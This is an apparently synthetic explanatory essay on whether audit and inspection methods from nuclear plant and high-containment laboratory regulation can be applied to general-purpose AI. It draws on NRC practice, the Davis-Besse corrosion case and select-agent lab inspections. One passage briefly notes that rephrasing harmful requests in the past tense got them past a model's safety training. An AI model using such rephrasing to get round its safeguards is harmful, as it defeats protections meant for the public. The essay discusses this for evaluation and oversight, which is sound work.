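# Can audits and inspections from nuclear safety and biosafety work for general-purpose AI?

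## What audits and inspections are, and what they assume

Audits and inspections check whether a machine, a site or an organisation meets a standard. Nuclear regulators rely on them for power plants, and biosafety authorities for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Researchers and policymakers have proposed using them for general-purpose AI too. This is AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind current chatbots and agents. Whether audits and inspections would work for AI depends on what they assume about the thing being checked.

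"Inspecting an AI" can mean inspecting the model, the system, the facility or the company. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. The system is what a customer uses, which is the model plus the software, tools, filters and settings around it. The facility might be the data centre that holds the parameters. The company is the one that trained the model and decides when to release it.

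### Evaluation, audit, inspection, certification

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon. Testers could send the chatbot two thousand requests for such help and count the refusals. This would be an evaluation, a test of what an AI model or system does or can do. An audit is a structured, independent check of claims, records and practices against a stated standard. To audit the company, an outside firm would read its published safety policy, ask for the test logs, interview the staff and report whether the company did what it had promised.

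An inspection is a direct examination of a site, system or activity by someone with the right to look, usually a public authority that can order corrections. For example, an official might enter an AI company's data centre, find that any contractor can copy the model's parameters, and order the company to fix the problem. In certification, an outside body attests in a document that a product or organisation meets a standard, and people who have not seen the evidence rely on that document. For example, a bank might buy the company's chatbot because the company holds a security certificate.

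Standards bodies separate these activities in roughly this way. *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a page from BSI, Britain's national standards body, lists testing, inspection and certification as separate functions that the supplier, the buyer or an outsider may perform. AI researchers use the terms more loosely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, uses "audit" for a formal review of either a model's performance or a company's compliance, including reviews by the company's own staff. The word has another meaning in social science. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes an "audit study" in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, giving similar applicants white-sounding or black-sounding names. The white-sounding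 names drew 50% more callbacks. Some tests of AI systems for bias follow that design and are also called audits. A company that advertises an audit of its model may therefore have bought anything from a batch of test questions to a long review of its records.

### The steps of an inspection

An international standard for inspection bodies, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary (ERA's *Inspection*), defines inspection as examining a product, process, service or installation and determining whether it conforms to requirements. The requirements may be specific, or general ones that the inspector applies "on the basis of professional judgment". This definition includes a written standard, an observation and a comparison between them. A regulator also needs a finding, which records the result, and a correction, which removes any fault.

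A pressure relief valve is one of the simplest safety devices that inspectors test. A spring holds the valve shut on a boiler until the pressure passes a set level, then steam pushes it open and escapes before the boiler bursts. Suppose the written standard requires the valve to open at 10 bar, give or take 0.3. The inspector mounts it on a test bench, raises the pressure, and sees it open at 11.2 bar. She records that this is 0.9 bar above the permitted range and forbids the owner to fire the boiler until he has fitted a new spring and the valve has passed a second test. An inspector at a reactor or a high-containment laboratory follows the same steps, with far more documentation.

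### Four preconditions

Each of these steps works only if something was already true of the boiler before the inspector arrived.

The inspector's observation depends on a *mapped architecture*. To know which valve to test, she uses a drawing that shows which vessel the valve protects and what lies between the two. Without the drawing, she may correctly report that the valve works but miss an unrecorded, closed stopcock that cuts it off from the boiler and leaves the boiler dangerous.

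A standard like this is largely a list of *known failure modes* turned into requirements. Springs weaken, seats corrode, and scale blocks the outlet, and engineers learned much of this from boilers that burst. If the plant switches to a new fluid that slowly hardens into gum around the valve seat, the valve can still pass every item on the list, because nobody has yet added a check for gum.

The inspector needs *measurable outputs* to make any comparison, meaning quantities that an instrument can read and that track the danger. A valve's opening pressure is one example. Without such a quantity, two competent inspectors can disagree about the same valve and have no way to settle the matter. A quantity that is easy to read but only loosely tied to the danger is arguably worse. A valve that opens at exactly 10 bar on a cold bench may stick at working temperature, and the recorded figure then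 gives the owner false confidence.

Finally, correction needs *intervention points*, places where someone can act on the finding before the harm happens. The boiler's owner can put out the fire and change the spring. But even a correct finding may not prevent harm if the boiler heats a hospital in midwinter and there is no backup, or if the spring breaks a month before the inspector's visit.

A missing map, an unknown failure or a poor measure makes a finding less reliable. If only the intervention point is missing, the finding may be sound, and even useful as a warning, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

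### Where the question comes from

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out the following May with contributions from 75 experts. Its section on risk management lists tools from other safety-critical industries that AI researchers might use. "Planned audits and inspection" comes first, followed by standardised documentation, redundant defences and guidelines that cover a system's whole life cycle. The report says that many of these approaches either do not apply directly to highly capable general-purpose models or have not been well studied for effectiveness. It attributes part of the difficulty to quantifying risk. Nuclear regulators can set a limit on the estimated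 probability of an accident, but methods for estimating such probabilities for general-purpose AI were still "nascent".

The full report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025 and involved 96 experts. It names biosafety and nuclear safety as industries the tools come from, and adds items such as safety buffers and the rule of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable to the list. The passage now opens with the claim that risk management strategies from other domains can be applied to general-purpose AI, and the earlier warning is reduced to a remark that translation "can be difficult" and that some guidance exists. Neither report's passage examines, tool by tool, what each requires of the thing it is applied to. The 2026 edition has since replaced both documents as a statement of the science, but that question is still worth asking.

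### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can put the matter as a short argument.

1. An inspection tells us something about safety only if the inspected thing has a mapped architecture, known failure modes, measurable outputs and intervention points.
2. General-purpose AI lacks these.
3. So inspections of general-purpose AI tell us little about its safety.

Much of the 2026 edition seems to support the second premise. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, because models spread what they have learned across billions or trillions of parameters. They also hold that testing before release cannot anticipate every way of failing. For example, harmful requests got past a model's safety training when someone rephrased them in the past tense. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds,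 they write, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They say less about intervention, but note that repairs after deployment disrupt the many services that depend on a model, and that the measures available at that stage have limited effect.

If the argument is right, an inspection could do harm as well as waste money. Mökander draws on Michael Power's study of financial auditing, which describes the audit as a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. That comfort is useful when the accounts are in order, but an inspector can sign a form even when the four preconditions are not met, and the public may mistake the signature for evidence.

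Still, the argument can be challenged in two places. First, its second premise treats each precondition as either met or unmet, but the evidence shows a matter of degree. Researchers often cannot trace an output, and tests miss some failures, so general-purpose AI meets the preconditions less fully than a boiler does. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that it falls so far short that findings carry almost no information. Second, boilers can also fall short and still be inspected. If the owner has lost the drawings, the inspector can still test the valve, provided she reports only on the valve. The definition of inspection also allows her to judge against a general requirement where no specific one exists.

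Partial knowledge of how a model works also makes it harder to show that the model is safe than to show that it is dangerous. An evaluator who gets a model to write usable instructions for a weapon has shown that it can do so, even if nobody understands the network well. An evaluator who tries and fails has learned much less. Bengio and colleagues make this point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They say that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, because testers often miss flaws, especially when they have little time or access. The sceptic's conclusion therefore seems to be a strong reason to doubt a report of no serious problems, but a rather weak reason to doubt a report of serious ones.

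Another reply to the first premise is that "the inspected thing" could be a model, a system, a facility or a company, and each may need different preconditions. An inspector checking who can enter a server room needs a floor plan, an access log and someone with the power to change the locks, but she doesn't need to know why the neural network running there produces one word rather than another. Mökander similarly divides the literature between technology-oriented audits, which examine an AI system's outputs for different inputs, and process-oriented audits, which examine a company's governance and quality control.

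Auditors also have safety reasons to look beyond the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. An auditor who tests a single component and draws a conclusion about the whole system makes what they call an abstraction error. Safety auditors in older industries spend much of their time on an organisation's habits for a similar reason. Mökander cites the engineer Nancy Leveson for the view that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling, and few from broken parts.

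But the easier something is to inspect, the less directly it tends to relate to the harm people fear. Good locks on the server room help show that nobody has stolen the model, but they don't show what the model will do for customers who use it legitimately. Audits of organisations have weaknesses too. Mökander writes that safety audits can decay into box-ticking that creates a false sense of security, that they depend on the audited company's cooperation, and that in the food industry they have reduced accidents but not ended them. A developer's safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe for a given use, is one attempt to combine evidence about the organisation with evidence about the model.

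### How much likeness a comparison needs

A cruder form of the sceptical argument holds that AI and nuclear technology are too different for lessons from one to apply to the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) addresses this argument. It reviews 43 works, found by searching academic databases and the web, that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI governance. The works cover four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz reports that critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They also point out that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about the risks.

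Hatz accepts most of these differences but denies that they settle the matter. On her reading, those who draw the comparison use it for purposes that do not need close similarity. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely, and it lets them discuss proposals that would otherwise sound extravagant. It also helps them avoid mistakes, because they can learn from finding out that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI, and why.

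That seems right within limits, though her sample favours it. She included only works that set out to draw insights from the nuclear case and made recommendations, so writers who think the comparison is useless were unlikely to be included. Her defence also covers learning from a comparison, and she grants that transferring a policy directly would require closer similarity. A government that plans to send inspectors to an AI company is trying to transfer a policy. For that purpose, the two cases need to be alike in the specific respects that inspections depend on, and general resemblance matters little.

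Research on domestic safety regulation comes closest to this question. Hatz describes it as relatively new and "quite optimistic". The researchers study nuclear power alongside aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. They want developers to set acceptable levels of risk in advance, and several want a single outside body with a clear mandate to oversee them. Few propose copying the whole nuclear model. In one adaptation that Hatz reports, private auditors under public supervision would check a company's governance and security, while a public body would itself carry out the model evaluations that matter most for safety.

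## How a nuclear power plant is inspected

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the safety rules for commercial reactors, licenses each plant, inspects it, and can order it to shut down. The company that runs the plant remains responsible for safety. Inspectors worry most about cooling, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops. If water no longer carries that heat away, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Three barriers stand between the fuel and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and a containment building of steel and concrete.

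### The written standard

A company that wants to run a reactor first gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's systems and includes calculations of how they would respond to a set of accidents. This report, the licence and the company's later commitments make up most of the *licensing basis*, the documents that state how the plant is built and must be run. An inspector who finds a valve shut can look up whether it should be open and what would happen in an accident if it stayed shut. The licensing basis therefore provides the map of the plant's systems that every later step needs, and a first list of known failure modes. Britain relies more on a safety case, in which the operator has to argue that the plant is safe.

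The essential points of the safety analysis become *technical specifications*, which form part of the licence. Federal rules (eCFR) require these specifications to come from the analysis. For example, if the analysis assumes that pressure in the cooling system never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC sets that as the limit. The specifications also contain *limiting conditions for operation*, which set the minimum equipment that must work while the reactor runs, and *surveillance requirements*, which are the tests that check this equipment.

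Diesel generators drive a nuclear plant's cooling pumps when the electricity grid fails. A plant has more than one so that the pumps can keep running if a generator breaks down. The NRC preserves this margin by requiring all the redundant parts of a safety system to be in working order. If a generator breaks down, the operator must follow the remedy in the specifications, usually a repair within a fixed time, or shut the reactor down. Part 53 of the eCFR, a newer route to a reactor licence, contains the same rule. The rule sets the point for intervention before anyone has found a fault. An inspector only has to show that the generator is broken and the time has run out, without having to persuade a reluctant manager that a broken generator is dangerous.

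### Inspectors on the site

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every large operating plant. They watch the control room, walk through the buildings, and read the company's own reports of faults. Specialists from the regional offices carry out longer inspections of areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Every plant receives this *baseline* programme, however well it performs. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site. The programme covers seven "cornerstones" of safety, including preventing the events that start accidents, keeping safety systems ready, preserving the barriers that contain radioactive material, and protecting the plant from sabotage.

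Inspectors can't look at everything in that time. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, found that a plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. So inspectors check a sample, and the NRC steers them towards the equipment that matters most to safety. In one procedure, they walk along a system and check that its equipment is set up correctly. In another, they look at fire protection, because internal fires account for a significant share of the estimated risk at current plants. Choosing samples this way works only if someone has already worked out which failures lead to accidents.

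The inspection procedure that produces the most findings checks how well the company finds and fixes its own problems. NRC staff report that it led to 972 findings over ten years, but only 12 were graded above the lowest level. None of those 12 came from the team that visited every two years. Inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work or when following up a particular fault.

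Operators also send the NRC *performance indicators*, such as how many unplanned shutdowns the plant has had, how often important safety systems have failed, and how much the cooling system leaks. These are measurable outputs, but the operator supplies the figures, and a plant can have few shutdowns while a part slowly wears out.

### How the NRC grades a finding

When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, they decide whether the problem is more than minor, then grade how serious it was. For faults in a running reactor, the grade depends on *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of times a year that the plant would suffer severe damage to its fuel. Analysts calculate this frequency through probabilistic risk assessment, since it can't be measured directly. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that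 the safety systems and the operators fail to deal with it. According to the GAO, the estimate for Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, was between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 15,000 a year.

A fault raises that frequency for as long as it lasts, and the size of the increase decides the colour of the finding.

| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The company corrects the fault; baseline inspections continue |
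| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection checks that the company has found the cause and fixed it |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A larger inspection also looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A wide inspection of the plant and its management; the NRC may order further action |

The NRC combines these colours with those of the performance indicators, so several white results can lead to the same response as one yellow. If it judges a plant's performance unacceptable, it can stop the plant from operating.

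Suppose technicians start a backup generator for its monthly test and it does not run. They discover that someone left a fuel valve shut after the previous test, 30 days earlier. Say the plant loses grid power once in 50 years on average, and that with this generator dead the chance of such a loss ending in core damage is higher by 1 in 200. Core damage frequency is then higher by 1/50 × 1/200, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The fault lasted 30 days out of 365, so the added risk is

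1/10,000 × 30/365 ≈ 8 in 1,000,000.

The finding is white. It would have been green if the fault had lasted three days, and yellow if it had lasted 37.

The grade does not depend on whether the grid worked throughout the 30 days, because the method covers the whole range of events that might have happened while the equipment was faulty, as the NRC (2000) explains in its inspection manual. The method's designers matched its thresholds to those of the performance indicators so that the two kinds of evidence could be counted together (NRC, 2021).

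Most findings never need so full a calculation. As NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) explains, a first screening passes the low-risk ones as green. When three radiation specialists inspected the Palisades plant in Michigan in early 2026, the result, in NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), was two green findings. Both involved breaches of NRC requirements, and the agency recorded them without issuing a formal citation. (Findings about radiation protection or security use other criteria but the same colours.)

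Any gap in the map or mistake in the list of failures makes the calculation less accurate than it looks. Inspectors have also not always been consistent in the earlier decision about whether a fault is more than minor. The NRC's four regions used to record very different numbers of green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013. In 2015 the agency trained its inspectors to apply the test more consistently, but in 2026 NRC staff still considered the questions open to subjective interpretation.

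The NRC rarely uses its most severe response, an order to shut down an operating plant. The GAO found only one such order in the 28 years to 2004, issued to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after the NRC discovered control room staff sleeping on duty.

### How the preconditions were built up

Inspectors checked nuclear plants long before they had these numbers. Early regulators chose a set of serious accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and made designers show that the plant could withstand each one. Inspectors could use these *design basis accidents* to identify which pumps and valves mattered and what standard they had to meet. But this approach didn't estimate how likely an accident was, and it largely left out accidents in which several safeguards fail together.

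In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), in which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his team estimated accident probabilities for whole plants. They used fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into larger ones. They concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had focused on. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but thought the study's stated uncertainties were much too narrow. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates themselves were too high or too low.

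In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to this sort of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, so their study had been useful even though its numbers were unreliable.

The NRC added other parts of the inspection system slowly. After Congress's auditors recommended it in 1978, the NRC set up an office to collect and analyse operating experience, so that plants could learn from faults at other plants. It later required an estimate of core damage frequency for every plant. NRC staff write that people regarded the process used to assess plants until 2000 as inconsistent and highly subjective. The present system, the Reactor Oversight Process, replaced it in April 2000.

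The central measure still comes from a model. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) examined for the NRC why regulators still needed such models when they had real accidents to study. One reason is surely that an inspector can learn little about a particular generator in Ohio from a handful of accidents around the world.

Nuclear inspectors therefore did useful work while the preconditions were only partly met. For decades they had a reasonable map of the plant and a partial list of failures, but no good measure of overall risk. They could have a broken pump repaired, but they couldn't say precisely how much the fault had added to the risk, and they were poorly placed to judge the whole plant's safety.

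### Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of 69 tubes that passed through the lid of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped sideways. Boric acid, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through a crack and eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid, where more than six inches of steel should have held the nozzle in place. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining remained, less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown. By the NRC's preliminary and very uncertain estimate, the lining might have held for another 2 to 13 months.

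On paper, Davis-Besse met all four preconditions. The engineers had drawings of every nozzle and knew the failure mode. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says that the industry and the NRC had considered the same sequence in 1993, in which a nozzle cracks, coolant leaks, and acid corrodes the lid. Both had judged it unlikely to go far because someone would notice the leak first. The operator measured leakage, and the NRC had the power to shut the plant down.

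The measurement was the weakest of the four, because the leak rate was easy enough to read but its limit had little to do with the danger of corrosion. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, later calculated that the leak beside the hole was about 0.025 gallons (0.1 litres) a minute, a fortieth of the limit. NRC investigators concluded that leaks too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly could corrode steel at around four inches a year. The plant's total unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. Inspectors knew this, but the figure was still far below one gallon and they did not press the point.

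There were other signs. The GAO found that workers had to clean boric acid from the containment building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, a job that had seldom been necessary before. Rust particles collected in the radiation monitors' filters. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant at the time.

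Inspectors saw the rust but missed the hole because they lacked knowledge that others at the NRC had. Specialists at the agency knew that leaking boric acid could destroy steel quickly, but the resident inspectors at the plant did not know what the rust might mean. A regional inspector who oversaw the company's examination of the lid in 2000 was unaware of the agency's warnings on the subject. The NRC had closed its office for analysing operating experience in 1999 to save effort. In 2000 it dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes, which inspectors had rarely found time to use.

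Plants with good reputations got less attention, and Davis-Besse received only green grades from April 2000 until workers found the hole. The regional office was busy with troubled plants elsewhere and had left a senior post for Davis-Besse unfilled for months. The new oversight process also kept minor issues out of inspection reports. The leakage counted as minor because it was within the limit, so it disappeared from the reports just as the corrosion was getting worse.

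The inspectors also trusted the company. FirstEnergy's records indicated that workers had cleaned the lid before the reactor restarted in 2000, but they had not finished. The NRC objected to the auditors that it has to rely on operators for complete and accurate information. The objection has some merit, and the auditors did not examine the company's own part. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, FirstEnergy later paid the NRC a fine of more than $5 million, then the largest in the agency's history, and $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice. But an inspection that works only when the operator's records are accurate is a weak check on the operator.

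The NRC had one more chance to intervene after another plant found large cracks in its nozzles in 2001. It asked similar plants to examine theirs by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring to inspect Davis-Besse. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down. However, the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and the reactor had to be shut down to get that proof. The staff accepted a compromise date in mid-February 2002.

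The NRC accepted the delay partly because of a risk estimate. Its analysts put the frequency of a cracked nozzle causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance of such a leak damaging the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gave an added core damage frequency of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The agency's later written assessment put the added probability of core damage over the seven extra weeks of operation at 1 in 200,000, ten times what NRC guidance treated as acceptable when an operator asks to relax its technical specifications. The estimate also left out corrosion. Consultants to the GAO thought that a proper analysis of the uncertainty would have cast doubt on the figure's value.

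The NRC's request for an examination did lead to the discovery, but the workers were looking for cracks and found the hole because a nozzle moved. Davis-Besse shows that the preconditions have to be met at the plant itself, not just somewhere in the industry. The inspector there has to know which failures to look for, and the measure she uses has to respond to them. The NRC drew much the same lesson. It trained inspectors to recognise corrosion, required closer examination of vessel lids, and reorganised how it shares experience from other plants.

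### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since decided to inspect less. In July 2025 it told inspectors to take the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the usual average. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners approved most of a larger set of reductions that the staff had proposed in February. Together with changes to security inspections, these cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two reactors would fall from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The resident inspectors stay and take over some of the regional specialists' work.

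The engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws in safety systems, shrink the most. They had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff proposed 175, but in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) the commissioners decided to hold the 175-hour inspection only every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Security inspections now use about half their former resources, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. The proposal behind that change called for retiring eight of eleven security procedures and cutting inspection time from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, as described in American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

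The argument for the cuts is that the plants' safety record has improved. The number of events that could have led towards core damage has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the early years of the programme. Since 2015, inspectors have made on average about 70% fewer findings above green each year than before, though part of that fall came from changes to the security thresholds. The NRC staff credit better maintenance, added equipment and changes to the plants that made any single failure less dangerous. But they concede that no exact formula links safety trends to the number of inspection hours a plant needs.

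This is evidence that plants have become safer, and no regulator of a younger technology could assemble comparable evidence. It is weaker evidence that plants need fewer inspectors, because they became safer while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at each site. The staff also looked especially closely at procedures that produced few findings. A procedure may produce few findings because the danger has gone, or because companies take more care over what they expect someone to check.

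Some of the changes relate directly to what went wrong at Davis-Besse. The staff proposed fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing surveys and the industry's performance. They proposed to drop the separate procedure for verifying performance indicators and move its main elements elsewhere. They also raised the threshold at which inspectors document a finding, so reports will contain fewer findings of very low significance. Companies must still correct those faults, but other people will have fewer recorded signs of a larger problem to connect. At least one staff member formally objected to the new threshold, and the NRC has kept that objection out of the public version of the paper.

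The agency is losing experienced people at the same time. Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). In September, the agency proposed a wider revision of its licensing and oversight rules (Goldberg, 2026, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*).

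The commissioners have asked for an assessment of the combined effects, with a target date of December 2028, and have allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. That safeguard depends on the decline showing up in the measurements, and at Davis-Besse every grade was still green when the nozzle tipped over.

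## How a high-containment laboratory is inspected

Inspectors of high-containment laboratories mainly check the rooms, equipment and people that keep pathogens inside. The laboratories work with these organisms even though biologists don't fully understand them. Biologists can read the whole genetic sequence of the plague bacterium, for example, but they can't work out from the sequence alone how small a dose will infect someone or how fast an outbreak will grow. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI models work inside, whereas a nuclear inspector can look up what each valve in a plant is for. Biosafety may therefore be a better precedent than nuclear power for general-purpose AI.

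### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists sort organisms into four *risk groups* by the harm they do. American laboratories use the National Institutes of Health's definitions, which Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces. Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Organisms in groups 3 and 4 can cause fatal disease. Treatment may exist for group 3 diseases but usually does not for group 4 diseases, which also pose a high risk to the wider community.

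A *biosafety level* (BSL) describes the laboratory and the way people work in it. There are also four levels, and each builds on the one below. The table follows *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a guide from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department.

| Level | Organisms | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Lab coats, a sink and a door; work on an open bench |
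| BSL-2 | A moderate danger if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Restricted access during work; ventilated safety cabinets for anything that splashes or sprays |
| BSL-3 | May spread through the air and kill | All work in cabinets; two interlocked doors; air that flows inward from the corridor; health checks for staff |
| BSL-4 | A high risk of deadly airborne infection, with no vaccine or treatment | An isolated zone or separate building; sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits; a shower on the way out |

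The risk of working with an organism depends on its group, the procedure and how competent the staff are. HIV is in group 3, for example, but a hospital can test blood for it at BSL-2, while a laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated batches needs BSL-3. WHO, the United Nations' health agency, admits that earlier editions of its laboratory manual encouraged the mistaken belief that a group 3 organism always needs a BSL-3 laboratory.

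In the United States, the scientist who leads a project chooses the project's biosafety level together with the institution's biosafety staff and committee. They consider how the organism spreads, how much of it causes infection, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then consider whether the experiment involves features that change the risk, such as needles, live animals, large volumes or anything that creates a fine spray, which are listed in guidance from Stony Brook University. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the national manual that defines the levels, is only advisory. The manual, edited at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, states that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions.

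### Registration

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the US Department of Agriculture, regulates work with a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Tuberculosis is not on the list, so the programme does not cover a BSL-3 laboratory that studies only tuberculosis. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions, of which 181 had approval to work at BSL-3 and eight at BSL-4.

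A university that wants to study plague must submit an application listing the organisms, rooms, planned experiments and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records, and in 2024 its checks led the programme to bar 18 people. Inspectors then visit to compare the application with the building, and the university may not acquire the bacteria until it passes.

The registration records what should be in each room and who may go in, so it serves the same purpose as a reactor's licensing basis. The university has to amend it before adding a laboratory or changing the work. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, and more than half changed the description of an experiment. Some experiments need separate permission, such as making an organism resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. These rules matter because researchers can alter the hazard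 itself, so a laboratory may no longer be safe enough for the work done in it.

### What the inspectors check

Inspectors return for a full review about every three years, when the registration is due for renewal, and make other visits in between, some without notice. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Inspectors check the stock of organisms against the inventory, the people who enter against the list of approved names, and the training records against the rules. An inventory is a weaker control for bacteria than for uranium, because a thief could take a trace from a vial, leave the vial in the freezer and grow more elsewhere.

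The physical barriers are easier to test. A BSL-3 laboratory keeps its air pressure below that of the corridor, so air flows in when someone opens the door. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023), a tester can confirm this by watching which way smoke drifts. Before the laboratory opens, an engineer also has to show that the airflow won't reverse when an exhaust fan breaks or when the power fails or returns. If the pressure briefly rises during the test, the engineer can hold a smoke stick at the foot of the closed door to see whether any air is escaping.

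Many laboratories also pass their exhaust air through HEPA filters, dense mats of fibre that trap fine particles. To test a filter, a technician releases an oil mist on one side and measures how much comes out on the other. The filter must stop at least 99.97% of the mist. In a second test, the technician scans the filter's surface and seal for pinhole leaks. If there are any, the laboratory must patch or replace the filter.

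Contaminated waste goes through an autoclave, which kills organisms with hot steam. A thermometer can confirm that the machine got hot enough, but the steam may not have reached the middle of a tightly packed bag. So laboratories often put a capsule of hardy bacterial spores in the load and try to grow them afterwards. If nothing grows, the steam probably sterilized the load.

Laboratories perform most of these tests themselves or hire contractors. On the Federal Select Agent Program's checklist, the inspector marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" beside statements, for example that the laboratory has tested its alarms in the past year. The regulation behind the checklist requires containment that is "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". This leaves room for judgement, but an inspector who spends her visit reading test certificates depends on the laboratory's records, much as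 the inspectors at Davis-Besse depended on the operator's. The certificates can also be old, because a laboratory has to repeat the simulated power failure only after a major change or a major problem. A ventilation system that has slowly deteriorated might go years without that test.

### Findings and suspensions

After a visit, the inspectors decide which of their observations are breaches of the regulations and how severe each one is. They have no equivalent of core damage frequency, so they cannot calculate the probability that a torn door seal will lead to an outbreak. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send its final report within 30 working days, or a warning within ten if the problem needs urgent action. In 2025 it issued 164 final reports and two urgent warnings. Nineteen of the reports were late because of a 43-day gap in government funding.

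A laboratory with systemic faults can agree to a monitored plan for correcting them. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix them or it may lose its registration. The programme can also suspend all or part of a registration when a breach endangers health, and the affected work then stops until the laboratory fixes the problem. In 2024, the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one institution for possible fines over its inventory and records.

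The programme's managers take the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules, but the number would also be small if inspectors were missing problems. The record of actual harm is therefore more informative. Since the programme began in 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories. This is encouraging, although a serious escape might not happen in two decades even under mediocre controls.

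Laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases to the programme in 2024. Eight of the losses were due to poor record keeping, and the institution recovered the missing material in the ninth. A "release" covers anything from a needle prick to a spill outside a safety cabinet, and none of the 273 made anyone ill.

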